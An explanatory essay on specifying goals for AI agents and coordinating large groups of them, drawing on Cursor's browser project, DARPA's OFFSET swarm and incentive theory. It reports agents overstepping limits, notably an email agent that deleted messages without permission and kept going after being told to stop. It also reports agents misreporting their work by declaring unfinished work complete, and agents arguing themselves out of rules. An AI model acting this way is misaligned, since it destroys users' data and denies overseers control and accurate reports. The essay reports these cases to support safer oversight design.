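One sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each inconsistency, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. All the tests passed. But in every one of these projects, the documentation was out of date. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't changed its code yet, the same sentence would lead agents to follow the old convention.

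The shop's owner can lower the risk by keeping descriptions of the site apart from her rules and saying where the agent can check them:

> I want faster pages because customers on phones give up before they reach the checkout.
> As of 3 March, product photos come from the supplier's server, which you can check in each photo's address.
> The spring price list is current, and the other list in that folder is old.
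> The full speed test takes 40 minutes, but testing one page takes ten seconds.
> If these notes are wrong about how the site works, go by the site and tell me. My limits on prices, the checkout and spending still apply.

The last sentence is necessary because an agent that always goes by the site might accept a wrong price that it found there.

### Reasons and rules

The owner also has to decide how much to explain. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the company wants its models to behave, argues for explaining the reasons behind rules. Rules can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly may defeat its purpose. An agent that understands the reason for a rule can handle cases the author never considered.

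Anthropic also argues that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than helping people. The shop's owner only writes instructions, so this argument about training doesn't apply to her, but the argument about unforeseen cases does. For example, her rule that photos must be at least 800 pixels wide doesn't ensure that they're sharp. If she adds that customers zoom in to check the stitching, the agent can infer that sharpness matters too, but not for a decorative background.

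The main objection is that reasons are harder to check than rules. A program can measure a photo's width, but two people may disagree about whether a customer can judge the stitching from it. An agent can also use a reason to argue for an exception, for instance that nobody zooms in on photos of socks. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, depend less on the agent's judgement and make manipulation harder. It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping create weapons that could cause mass casualties, and favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe.

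A rule that can be checked can also be enforced. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in instruction files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with these checks and 67.0 per cent when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Someone would have to choose a number before turning "customers zoom in to check the stitching" into such a check.

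The owner can give both a rule and its reason, as in "Photos must be at least 800 pixels wide, because customers zoom in to check the stitching." A program enforces the width, and the agent uses the reason to make choices that the width leaves open. The reason may also help the agent notice when a rule is out of date. For example, "Use print because we have no logging system yet" becomes doubtful once every module uses logging. Xu and Wu's examples are rules without reasons, so whether agents would act on that doubt is still unknown.

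### How information gets lost in long runs

An agent can also lose information it had at the start. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long run, the instructions, files and results of earlier actions fill the window. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the agent continues from the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer has it.

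This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she described asking OpenClaw, an agent running on her computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and telling it, "don't action until I tell you to." *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer.

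Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she says she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. A lost instruction would explain why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why it continued after she had sent several new messages telling it to stop.

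If Yue is right about compaction, her test inbox was too small to trigger it and so could not have revealed the problem. A trial on a few copied pages would have the same limitation, so the shop's owner should also test a run long enough for compaction to occur. A limit that survives one compaction could still be lost in a later one. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a limit, the limit has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries (0.95¹⁰).

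Agents can also stop following an instruction that is still in their context. In an analysis that McMillan had not planned, the odds that the agent added the required comment fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function it wrote. The decline was uneven. Agents that missed the comment typically first did so at about the fourth function, and one of the three longer tasks showed no clear decline. Compaction is an unlikely cause, because half of the sessions took no more than 14 turns.

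The owner can protect her instructions by keeping the purpose, facts and limits in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction. The agent can record its decisions in another file, as OpenAI's team had Codex do for complex work, so that it doesn't undo a change because it no longer has the reason for it. The owner also needs an enforced limit on actions that she can't reverse. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, she could not have lost any messages when an instruction went missing.

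## Dividing one goal among many agents

The web shop's owner now puts 200 agents on her 2,000 pages and gives each of them the specification she wrote for a single agent. Under that specification, an agent that can't fix every page should start with the most visited ones, so all 200 may open the home page at once. Her goal for the site doesn't determine which agent should do what. She could give each agent its own pages or its own type of problem, or have several agents attempt the same page and keep the best version.

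Suppose someone gives each of 200 agents ten pages of a website and the goal of making them load in under two seconds. The server has a fast memory with room for 500 pages. An agent puts its ten pages there, measures their load times and reports success. Other agents then do the same and push the first agent's pages out. All 200 agents can report success while 1,500 of the site's pages are still slow.

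In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which goals a designer should give individual agents so that a large group with little central control does well at its overall goal. The fast memory is an example of the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking what suits them.

A router in a computer network usually sends each packet by the route that looks quickest for that packet, even if this causes congestion elsewhere. Adding a link to such a network can make it slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, report simulations in which they gave routers individual goals derived from the performance of the whole network. These routers carried substantially more traffic than routers that looked for the quickest route, even though the latter had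 more information.

### Four agents and sixteen defects

Suppose four agents look for defects in a site that has two parts. Part A has 10 defects and part B has 6. Each agent can search only one part, and agents in the same part find the same defects.

Under individual credit, an agent's score is the number of defects it finds. An agent scores 10 for searching part A and 6 for searching part B, whatever the others do, so all four agents choose A. The group finds 10 defects, although it would find all 16 if one of them searched B instead.

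Under shared credit, every agent's score is the group's total. An agent that moves from A to B raises that total from 10 to 16, so it has a reason to move.

Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward is the group's result with the agent minus the group's result without it:

difference reward = G(all agents) − G(all agents except this one)

When all four agents are in A, removing one leaves the total at 10 defects, so the reward for staying is 10 − 10 = 0. If one agent moves to B, the group finds 16 defects with it and 10 without it, so the reward for moving is 16 − 10 = 6. Wolpert and Tumer named one version of this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him.

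| Rule | Score for staying in A | Score for moving to B | Defects the group finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual credit | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Shared credit | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 6 | 16 |

Shared credit and the difference reward always favour the same moves, because the amount the difference reward subtracts doesn't depend on what the agent does. A move that adds 6 to the group's total also adds 6 to the agent's difference reward.

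Splitting the credit for each defect among the agents that found it works in this example, but it can fail when B has fewer defects. Each agent in A gets 2.5 and could get 6 in B, so one of them moves. If B had only 2 defects, an agent would get 2 for moving and 2.5 for staying, so all four would stay in A and the group would miss the two defects in B. Under the difference reward, an agent would still have reason to move, because it would get 2 for moving and 0 for staying.

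Once one agent has moved to B, the three in A each have a difference reward of 0, because any one of them could leave without loss. But if the owner dismissed all three, the group would find 10 fewer defects. The agents also shouldn't all react at once. If all four see that B is worth 6 and move there together, the group finds only 6 defects.

Companies that train agents to work in teams can use these rewards directly, but the shop's owner has to express them in words. Telling each agent to "find as many defects as you can" amounts to individual credit. "Find defects that aren't on the shared list yet" is close to the difference reward, as long as every agent can read the list and adds to it promptly.

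### Why shared credit is a weak signal

Shared credit is simpler to calculate, but as the group grows, an agent can learn less from it about its own work. Wolpert and Tumer compare shared credit to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company, but in a large company an employee can hardly see how anything she does affects the share price.

Suppose the number of defects that each of 200 agents finds in a round varies independently, with a standard deviation of 3. The variance is 3² = 9 for one agent's finds and 200 × 9 = 1,800 for the group's total. To estimate the average number of defects one of its methods finds per round, with a standard error of half a defect, an agent needs 9 / 0.5² = 36 rounds if it sees only its own finds, but 1,800 / 0.5² = 7,200 rounds if it sees only the group's total.

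Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect on 60 simulated agents that learned which nights to visit a bar. A night scored low if too few or too many agents came. Across six versions of the problem, the number of nights each agent attended ranged from one to six a week. Agents that learned from the shared reward did poorly in every version. Agents did well in every version when their reward compared their choice with an average one. When a different difference reward compared their choice with going out every night, they did poorly if they could attend only a few nights. The result therefore also depends on how the calculation defines "without the agent".

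Language models that train as a team have a related problem. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver then answers a mathematics question. Under a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit for a correct answer even if the Solver would have found it alone. They instead based the Thinker's reward on the pair's result minus the Solver's result without the Thinker.

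On a test called MATH500, the four models trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with the shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. The new reward also used more computation, because the Solver had to answer each question twice. The problem of scale hardly arises in a team of two, so these results don't show how much a group of 200 would benefit. *COSAC* (2026) reports that separate credit helped teams of four small models most clearly when the reward depended on all of them agreeing, but the test had only ten questions.

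### What the difference reward requires

Calculating an agent's difference reward requires working out what the group would have achieved without it. This is easy for the defects if the list records who found each one, because the reward is then the number of defects that only that agent found. A difference reward can even require less information than a shared reward. In the version of the bar problem where agents go out one night a week, one of the difference rewards requires only the attendance on the agent's own night, while the shared reward requires the attendance on all seven.

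The calculation is this simple only if the agents don't influence each other, as Wolpert and Tumer assumed in their bar experiment. Suppose one agent tells another where to find a defect, and both report it. Crossing the first agent off the list leaves the defect on it, so the first agent gets no credit, even though the second would have missed the defect without the tip. Agents that learn from such a score have a reason not to share tips.

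Measuring an agent's influence properly requires rerunning the work from the point where the agent acted. In a physical system this is often expensive or impossible. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that it is possible for agents that communicate only through recorded text. Their method replaces one message with another that the same agent might have written, then has the later agents finish the job again. Repeating this several times shows how much better or worse the original message was than the alternatives.

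Chen and colleagues replace an agent's message instead of deleting it because deletion changes more than that agent's contribution. If a planner's message is deleted, the next agent has no plan to work from, and the score also reflects the effect of the missing plan. In a team of two agents, they ran each alternative message four times and ranked the alternatives by result. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16 separate runs. A model trained to predict the value of each message reached only 0.29.

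The method works only if the record contains everything that affects the outcome. Agents on a frozen copy of the shop could meet this condition, but agents on the live site couldn't, because nobody can replay Tuesday morning's customer visits. The number of runs also grows with the number of decisions. Each decision needs at least two alternatives to compare, so one decision by each of 200 agents would take at least 400 partial runs. Chen and colleagues tested teams that made between 2 and 10 decisions.

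Even then, the scores don't show whether the group had the right number of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that this would require a comparison with a run that never took place. If the edits don't build on each other, the shop's owner can do a simpler check by undoing one agent's edit on a copy of the site, running the speed test again and comparing the two results.

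### Holmström's theorem on teams

The four difference rewards in the defect example add up to 6, although the group found 16 defects. This doesn't matter for scores, but a team that divides up money can pay out only what it has. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that this restriction makes it impossible to give every member the right incentive. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in full under these assumptions:

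- The team has at least two members, and each chooses how hard to work.
- Effort has a cost that only the member who makes it bears, and members care only about their pay minus this cost.
- Nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on the team's total output.
- More effort by any member always raises output, but each further bit of effort adds no more than the one before.
- The members divide the whole output among themselves.

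The efficient level of effort maximizes output minus everyone's costs. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing the output makes this level an equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing only their own effort.

If ten team members divide everything equally, a member who works an extra hour and produces $50 more receives only $5 of it. She won't work that hour if she values the effort at $20, although the team as a whole would gain $30 after subtracting her effort.

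More complicated rules fail for a related reason. At the efficient level, a member's last bit of work adds about as much value as the effort it takes. Suppose one member skips it, which saves him $1 of effort and lowers output by $1. Deterring him requires cutting his pay by at least $1. But nobody can see who slacked, so all ten members' pay must fall by at least $1 each, or at least $10 in total. Because the members always divide exactly what they produce, their total pay can fall by only $1.

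A team can remove the incentive to slack by not dividing all of its output among its members. Suppose four members can produce $1,000 if each makes an effort that costs $150. An outsider pays each of them $200 if they reach $1,000 and nothing if they don't. A member who slacks saves at most $150 and loses $200, so nobody gains by being the only one to slack. The outsider keeps the remaining $200, or the whole output if the team falls short. Holmström saw this as a reason firms with separate owners may do better than partnerships.

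Under this scheme, a member who expects a colleague to slack has no reason to work, because they expect to lose the bonus anyway. Rasmusen (*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, 1987) showed that such contracts don't generally produce the efficient effort when members dislike risk.

Only some of the assumptions hold for software agents. The shop's agents have no free time to protect, so they lose nothing by making an effort unless someone penalizes them for it. The owner would do that if she scored each agent on a 1/200 share of the credit for the group's speed, minus its own computing costs. The full cost of a long test would then come off the agent's score, but only 1/200 of the benefit would be added. The owner can also see from the logs what each agent did, but not how much it was worth.

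The last assumption matters most, and it doesn't apply to scores. The owner can credit each of the 200 agents with the entire result, even though the total credit is then 200 times what the group achieved. This shared credit removes the incentive problem in Holmström's theorem, but the signal remains weak. The free-riding in Li and colleagues' experiments also has a different cause. The Thinker has no effort to save, but when the pair succeeds, training reinforces whatever the Thinker did, including unhelpful reasoning.

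The theorem applies much more directly if the agents' owners get paid. If four companies each supply 50 agents and equally split a fee that depends only on the site's final speed, each company pays for all its own computing but receives a quarter of any extra fee. Ranking the companies against each other has drawbacks too. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. A company that discovered the slow advertising script might not tell the others.

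### Limits on the group's total

A limit that is safe for one agent can also be too loose when it applies separately to many agents. The owner allows each agent 10 requests a second, so 200 agents can send 2,000 a second without any of them breaking its limit, but her server can handle only 1,000. The one-minute limit on taking the site offline has the same flaw, since 200 agents could each take it offline for a minute.

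An overloaded server also spoils the agents' measurements. Pages take four seconds to load because the agents are all testing them, so the agents start repairing pages that were fine.

She could lower each agent's quota to 1,000 / 200 = 5 requests a second. Or she could set up a shared budget, a common counter from which each agent must reserve a request before sending it. A third option is a central gate, which is a program between the agents and the server that lets through at most 1,000 requests a second. The table shows the most requests that could reach the server each second if every active agent tries to send 10:

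| Method | 50 agents active | 200 agents active | 300 agents active | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 5 each | 250 | 1,000 | 1,500 | It wastes capacity in a small group and fails in a larger one |
| Shared budget of 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | An agent skips the counter, or a few agents use up the budget |
| Central gate at 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Requests pile up, and all work stops if the gate fails |

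A quota needs no communication between agents, so it is the most robust choice when the group's size is fixed and each agent needs about the same amount. It works less well for spending, because the owner's $2,000 split among 200 agents is $10 each, and no agent could buy a $50 tool that would speed up every page.

A shared budget lets the agent with the best use for the money spend it, but two agents may each see that $50 is left and spend it. To prevent this, the software must check and reduce the balance in a single step before each purchase. Muruaga's gateway updates its budgets this way.

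The gate is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. But if they keep sending 2,000 requests a second, the queue grows by 1,000 every second. After a minute, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait another minute. The gate therefore has to signal agents to slow down, and the speed test must start its clock when a request leaves the queue. For the server, the owner could combine a gate with a small quota so that no single agent fills the queue.

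In Muruaga's system, a budget can only shrink as it passes from an agent to the agents it starts. A rule that no agent may pass on more than it has isn't enough, because a planner with $2,000 could still promise $2,000 to each of 20 other agents. The total it hands out must also be no more than it has left.

### Instructions that work for any number of agents

The quota of 5 requests failed when the group grew to 300 agents because the owner had calculated it for 200. Instructions such as "agent 12 fixes pages 111 to 120" can also fail when the group changes, because no other agent fixes those pages if agent 12 crashes.

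In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022) built an interface on which a person draws the areas that a group of robots should explore and the areas it should avoid. Every robot receives the whole drawing and divides its time among the areas according to their importance, taking into account an estimate of how long the entire group has already spent in each one.

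No robot has an area of its own, so the robots don't have to divide the map again when one fails or joins. The command stays in force until the person redraws it, which she can do at any time. In other designs, she steers a few leader robots that the rest follow, but this works less well if a leader breaks down. Meyer and colleagues demonstrated their system with up to 50 robots in a simulator and a smaller team outdoors. They report that performance declined gradually as the number of robots fell.

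The shop's owner can write her instructions in a similar way:

| Depends on the number of agents | Works for any number |
|---|---|
| Agent 12 fixes pages 111 to 120 | Take the most visited slow page that nobody has claimed |
| Agents 1 to 120 work on product pages | 60 per cent of the work goes to product pages |
| Each agent sends at most 5 requests a second | All agents together send at most 1,000 requests a second |
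| Agent 7 edits the shared page template | Only one agent at a time edits the shared page template |

If 60 per cent of the work should go to product pages, a team of ten agents would assign six to them, while a single agent would spend 60 per cent of its time on them.

These instructions rely on shared records that the older versions didn't need. Agents must see which pages others have claimed, and a claim has to expire if the agent that made it crashes. Agents also have to know how much work has already gone into product pages, as Meyer and colleagues' robots track the time spent in each area. The instructions mean the same thing for any number of agents, but the results will differ. A single agent can follow every line in the right-hand column and still take weeks to finish.

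### What gets lost between agents

In a large group, most agents may never see the owner's own words. Cursor's system, for example, has planner agents that divide up the work and worker agents that carry it out. With one more layer in between, the shop owner's instructions might change like this:

| Written by | Instruction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Photos look as sharp as they do now, and reviews, videos and size guides stay. Nothing else that customers use should get worse. | |
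| The planner | Make the shoe pages lighter without losing photo quality or reviews. | Videos, size guides and the general condition |
| A team leader | Get page 812 under 500 kilobytes. Keep the photo and the reviews. | The sharpness of the photo |

The worker compresses the photo heavily, deletes the size guide and reports that page 812 is now 480 kilobytes. This satisfies its instruction. Both rewritten versions are reasonable summaries, and a reader without the original wouldn't notice a mistake in either.

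Tomašev and colleagues explain why agents in such a chain might not object to an instruction. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. For today's AI agents, that range includes nearly everything their safety training and system instructions don't rule out. If the second agent in a chain slightly misunderstands the first, the third will carry out the misunderstanding. A capable planner may also leave out details because it overestimates what the worker knows, and a worker inclined to please may not ask for them.

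They base this argument on studies of people and did not measure how much content chains of agents lose. Related evidence covers single steps. Shattuck's officers often misjudged their superior's intent after just one handover, and Qu and colleagues' agents overstepped more often when they lacked the block stating their permitted scope. A worker is in the same position if a planner leaves that block out, but Qu and colleagues did not test how often planners do this.

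An omission does the most damage near the top of the hierarchy. If the planner leaves out the condition about the size guides, none of the workers receive it, but if the leader of a team of 20 leaves it out, the other teams still have it.

Software outside the models can keep limits on authority in place when agents delegate tasks. In Muruaga's system, an agent that receives a task may use only the files and actions that both the delegating agent's permissions and its own role allow. It is also barred from every combination of actions forbidden to the delegating agent. The software calculates these limits at each handover, so a planner can't drop a restriction by failing to mention it.

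No program can do the same for "photos look as sharp as they do now". The simplest protection is for the harness to attach the owner's original specification to every worker's task. The planner then only has to add which part of the work is the worker's. The outcome she wrote for one agent is about 80 words long, so attaching it adds little to each task. She should also state that her wording takes priority over the planner's when they conflict. If a worker asks about the size guides, the harness should direct it first to her text and then to her, because the team leader has only the planner's summary.

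## Running a large group of agents toward one goal

The web shop's owner could give 200 agents the same text, a shared list of pages and a limit on their total requests, and still not know how well they would work together. Cursor learned how well hundreds of language-model agents work together when it had them build a web browser. DARPA, a US military research agency, had already learned this about robots when one person commanded a hundred or more at once.

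### How Cursor organised its agents

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes starting the browser project with a single agent. He asked Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to plan a browser engine and kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the overall project and often said it had finished when it was far from done. Lin then had the agent divide the work into tasks and started other agents on them by hand. This was faster but not much better, because the agents couldn't communicate.

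In Lin's first design for a larger group, all agents had the same role. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, then chose a task and recorded it there. Agents had to lock the file before changing it so that two couldn't write to it at once. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as one to three normally would. A version without locks reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided large, difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the web shop, agents organised this way might compress photos all day and never touch the shared page template, even if the template caused most of the delay.

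Lin then gave the agents fixed roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. If the agents discovered a flaw in the plan, they couldn't correct it until the next round.

In the third design, the executor also did the planning, and Lin later removed the judge. The executor could now change its plan at any time. But it also had to do research, start workers, check on them, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the work was done. It started pausing at random, doing the workers' tasks itself and declaring the project finished before it was. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs.

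The final design has a root planner that is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can hand part of the work to another planner, which can divide its part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns, discoveries and departures from the task. The planner can then adjust its plan without waiting for the other workers.

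This system ran for a week without human intervention. It made about 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that the browser has more than a million lines of code. At one minute per commit, about 17 reviewers would be needed to keep up with the peak rate.

Some of that speed came from accepting errors. When Lin required every commit to be entirely correct, a single typo could stop the whole group, because many agents would try to fix it at once and interfere with each other. He had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. After he dropped both the requirement and the integrator, the error rate stayed small and steady. He suggests fixing the remaining errors in a final pass before release.

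The shop's owner could work this way on her test copy, where a layout can stay broken for an hour without harming anyone. She should be stricter about prices, because any wrong price that the final pass misses will reach customers. So her program that undoes price changes should keep running while the agents fix the layouts among themselves.

### What Cursor's instructions left out

Once the agents could work together, the gaps in their instructions became easier to see. Lin had told them to implement the specs, meaning the published standards for how browsers handle web pages. The instruction didn't rank the features in those standards by importance, and agents spent a lot of time on the many that hardly any website uses.

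The early instructions also didn't mention speed, because Lin had assumed the agents would make the browser reasonably fast. The agents balanced speed with their other goals only after he asked for it explicitly and added timeouts, which stop a program that runs too long.

He had also told the agents to build the browser from scratch, but they used existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. For a later run, he explained when they could use outside code and listed forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem. The first version had a more serious flaw because Lin had asked for a simple browser that didn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, and the agents settled on a design that couldn't grow into a full browser. The shop's owner could make the same mistake by asking for fast pages this season, then have to rebuild everything for the next catalogue.

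Lin also noticed that small changes in wording had large effects. Planners told to create "many tasks" created only a few, but they were much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. The instruction "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish the work. It is a constraint, and anyone can search the code for violations, such as TODOs (notes that mark unfinished code). Listing specific things to do made agents concentrate on those and neglect the rest, much like the shop owner's growing list of criteria.

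All of this is Cursor's account of its own system. Lin changed the models, the instructions and the harness as he went along, and he ran no controlled comparison. For example, the run with the list of forbidden libraries also split the code into many separate packages. Agents then spent far less time compiling and worked several times faster, but nobody can say how much of the speedup came from the new instructions. Commits are also a poor measure of progress, because when one agent breaks a feature and another repairs it, the count rises by two.

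Lin believes that the prompts matter more than the harness or the models, but his project had no comparison group, so it can't establish that. Its failures are more informative because some problems, such as 20 agents doing the work of three, are obvious without one.

### One commander and a hundred robots

According to DARPA's summary of *OFFSET*, the programme aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more air and ground robots in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team at the final exercise, held in November 2021 in a US Army training town. The robots had to search the town for a valuable target and secure it. Printed tags stood for clues, bombs and enemies, and some could disable a robot that came too close.

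*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the swarm had 81 to 93 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones on the main days of the study. The largest number under a single commander was 226.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave commands called tactics. With two clicks, the commander could order a search of the outside of a building. Software called the dispatcher then chose five suitable drones nearby, four to inspect the walls and one for the roof, and each drone planned its own route. The commander could also choose the robots individually. Before a mission, the team combined many tactics into a plan, and the commander launched each part with a single command.

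Most of these commands were more specific than a goal but less detailed than step-by-step instructions. A person chose which buildings to search and when, and the drones worked out how to reach them. Nobody gave the swarm only the goal of finding the target.

Walker and colleagues report 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, compared with 33 in the previous one. Shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours, so the swarm received a new tactic every 24 to 86 seconds on average. Walker and colleagues attribute the increase to a better interface, which let the commander give work to more robots. But the figure doesn't distinguish new assignments from tactics that corrected something that had gone wrong.

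Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) crossed the overload threshold. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Adams says in Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that launching a prepared plan hardly affected the workload, while preparing an individual tactic raised it until the commander had issued the command.

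The 3 per cent figure is rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues had to take the visual workload from an older model, even though watching a swarm is largely visual work. The noise meter failed in every session, and stress probably raised some of the other readings. The study also had only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newcomer might have struggled much more.

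The commanders also had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the dispatcher and sometimes told them which tactics to use. The trials show that one trained person can give the commands for a swarm this size, but not that one person can run the whole operation alone.

### When the commander had to step in

Robots often blocked each other. They took off from a small area, and their satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres. The commander usually waited for them to find a way out, but could also nudge them, stop them or call them back. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander stepped in earlier than usual to get the swarm moving.

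During the 35-minute visit, 16 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent during the rest of the shift. The early interventions may have contributed, but the commander also reported a lot of stress and was trying to keep as many robots as possible in the air. Walker and colleagues cite earlier research in which swarms sometimes did better when their operator left them alone for a while after a command. A new command can interrupt the robots before they have finished adjusting to the last one.

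The longest overload came the next day, when the team had only 30 simulated robots running. These were harder to manage than a hundred responsive robots because the network had failed repeatedly, and the commander was trying to issue tactics to a system that didn't carry them out.

Choosing robots by hand was difficult too. The dispatcher treated real and simulated robots alike, so it could launch a real drone while people were standing near it. In one shift, a commander had to pick out simulated drones one at a time, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander later described feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher couldn't be trusted with such choices. Commanders also learned from experience which robots were faulty, but the dispatcher kept assigning them work.

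In these trials, individual robot failures took up a lot of the commander's attention, even though developers often promote swarms as able to lose a few members without much harm. Late in a mission, the commander often ended up directing robots one by one. Walker and colleagues concluded that they should probably have built the controls for individual robots first and added the swarm commands later.

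Before she starts all 200 agents, the shop's owner should likewise have a way to inspect, stop and replace any one of them. It also helps if agents can handle routine failures without her. In the OFFSET swarm, a drone with a low battery could call a replacement and fly back on its own.

### Two breaches or two hundred

Even rare mistakes become likely in a large group. Suppose each of 200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule during a run, and one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then:

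chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

The average number of breaches is 200 × 0.01 = 2 per run.

Now suppose the agents never make such mistakes separately, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner's wording misleads all of them in the same way. Ninety-nine runs out of a hundred then have no breaches and the remaining one has 200, so the average is still two per run.

A group with team leaders can fall between these cases. If ten leaders each instruct 20 agents, and each leader has a 1 per cent chance of passing on a faulty instruction, the chance of any breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent:

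| Source of the mistake | Chance of at least one breach | Breaches when it happens | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 87% | Usually 1 to 4 | 2 |
| One of ten team leaders | 10% | Usually 20 | 2 |
| Wording that misleads everyone | 1% | 200 | 2 |

Which case is worst depends on the harm. If each breach breaks a page that costs $10 to repair, the average cost is $20 in all three cases. If the first breach exposes the shop's whole customer list, independent mistakes are by far the worst, because they cause that harm in 87 per cent of runs. If the shop can cope with two broken pages but not 200, the owner should worry most about misleading wording.

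It is more practical to give the agents no access to the customer list than to rely on more careful instructions, which won't be enough. To keep the whole group's risk at 1 per cent, each agent's independent risk would have to be about 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. The owner would need tens of thousands of trial runs just to measure a risk that small.

Shared mistakes are easier to find than isolated ones. If the wording has misled all 200 agents, the owner will see the mistake in the first agent's work she checks. If only two agents have made a mistake, checking 20 of the 200 gives her just a 19 per cent chance of finding either. She can therefore run five agents first and start the other 195 only if the work looks right. A misreading then causes five breaches instead of 200, but the trial has to include pages where the rule matters.

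In Cursor's project, major problems tended to recur across many agents. For example, many agents ran the same command to discard changes at the same time and held each other up. That isn't surprising when agents share a model, instructions and tools.

Agents also failed individually, and Lin designed the system so that others could then recover or try another approach. But that doesn't help when agents misread their instructions in the same way, because a replacement reads the same instructions.

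### When agents can talk to each other

Robot swarms and groups of language models share some of these difficulties. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) cites earlier research in which a swarm achieved more as it grew, although each robot achieved less, until adding more robots made the whole swarm perform worse. Adding agents doesn't help if they all have to wait for the same thing. The robots competed for space above the launch area, and Cursor's agents competed for a lock and later for the integrator.

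Both projects also overloaded whoever was in charge. Cursor's executor had too many jobs, and so did the OFFSET commander whenever the automation became unreliable. Delegating more decisions helped both, but only when the agents or robots could handle them.

The purpose of a command can also get lost in either kind of group. An OFFSET tactic tells robots to search a building without giving the reason. When two commanders shared the swarm in the last session, neither could see the purpose of the other's tactics. The commanders divided the town and called out before sending robots near the boundary. A worker agent has a similar problem when its planner passes on a task without the owner's reason for it.

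Other difficulties affect only robots or only software agents. Wind can bring down a drone, and a robot can't practise on a copy of the town the way a software agent can work on a copy of the code. A software agent, however, may stop halfway through a task and write a convincing report that it has finished.

The OFFSET robots and language-model agents differ most in what they can tell each other. The robots shared their positions, obstacles and discoveries in formats that engineers had chosen. A robot could report a wrong position, but it couldn't suggest a different mission. Language-model agents can send each other anything they can put into words, including a misunderstanding of the task or an argument for ignoring a rule.

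Messages can therefore turn one agent's mistake into everyone's. In the earlier example, there was an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 200 agents would break a rule on its own. If every other agent copied the first one that did, there would be an 87 per cent chance of 200 breaches, and the average number would rise from 2 to about 173. Real agents won't copy everything they read, and some may point out the mistake, but the owner can no longer assume that a mistake one agent makes on its own will stay small.

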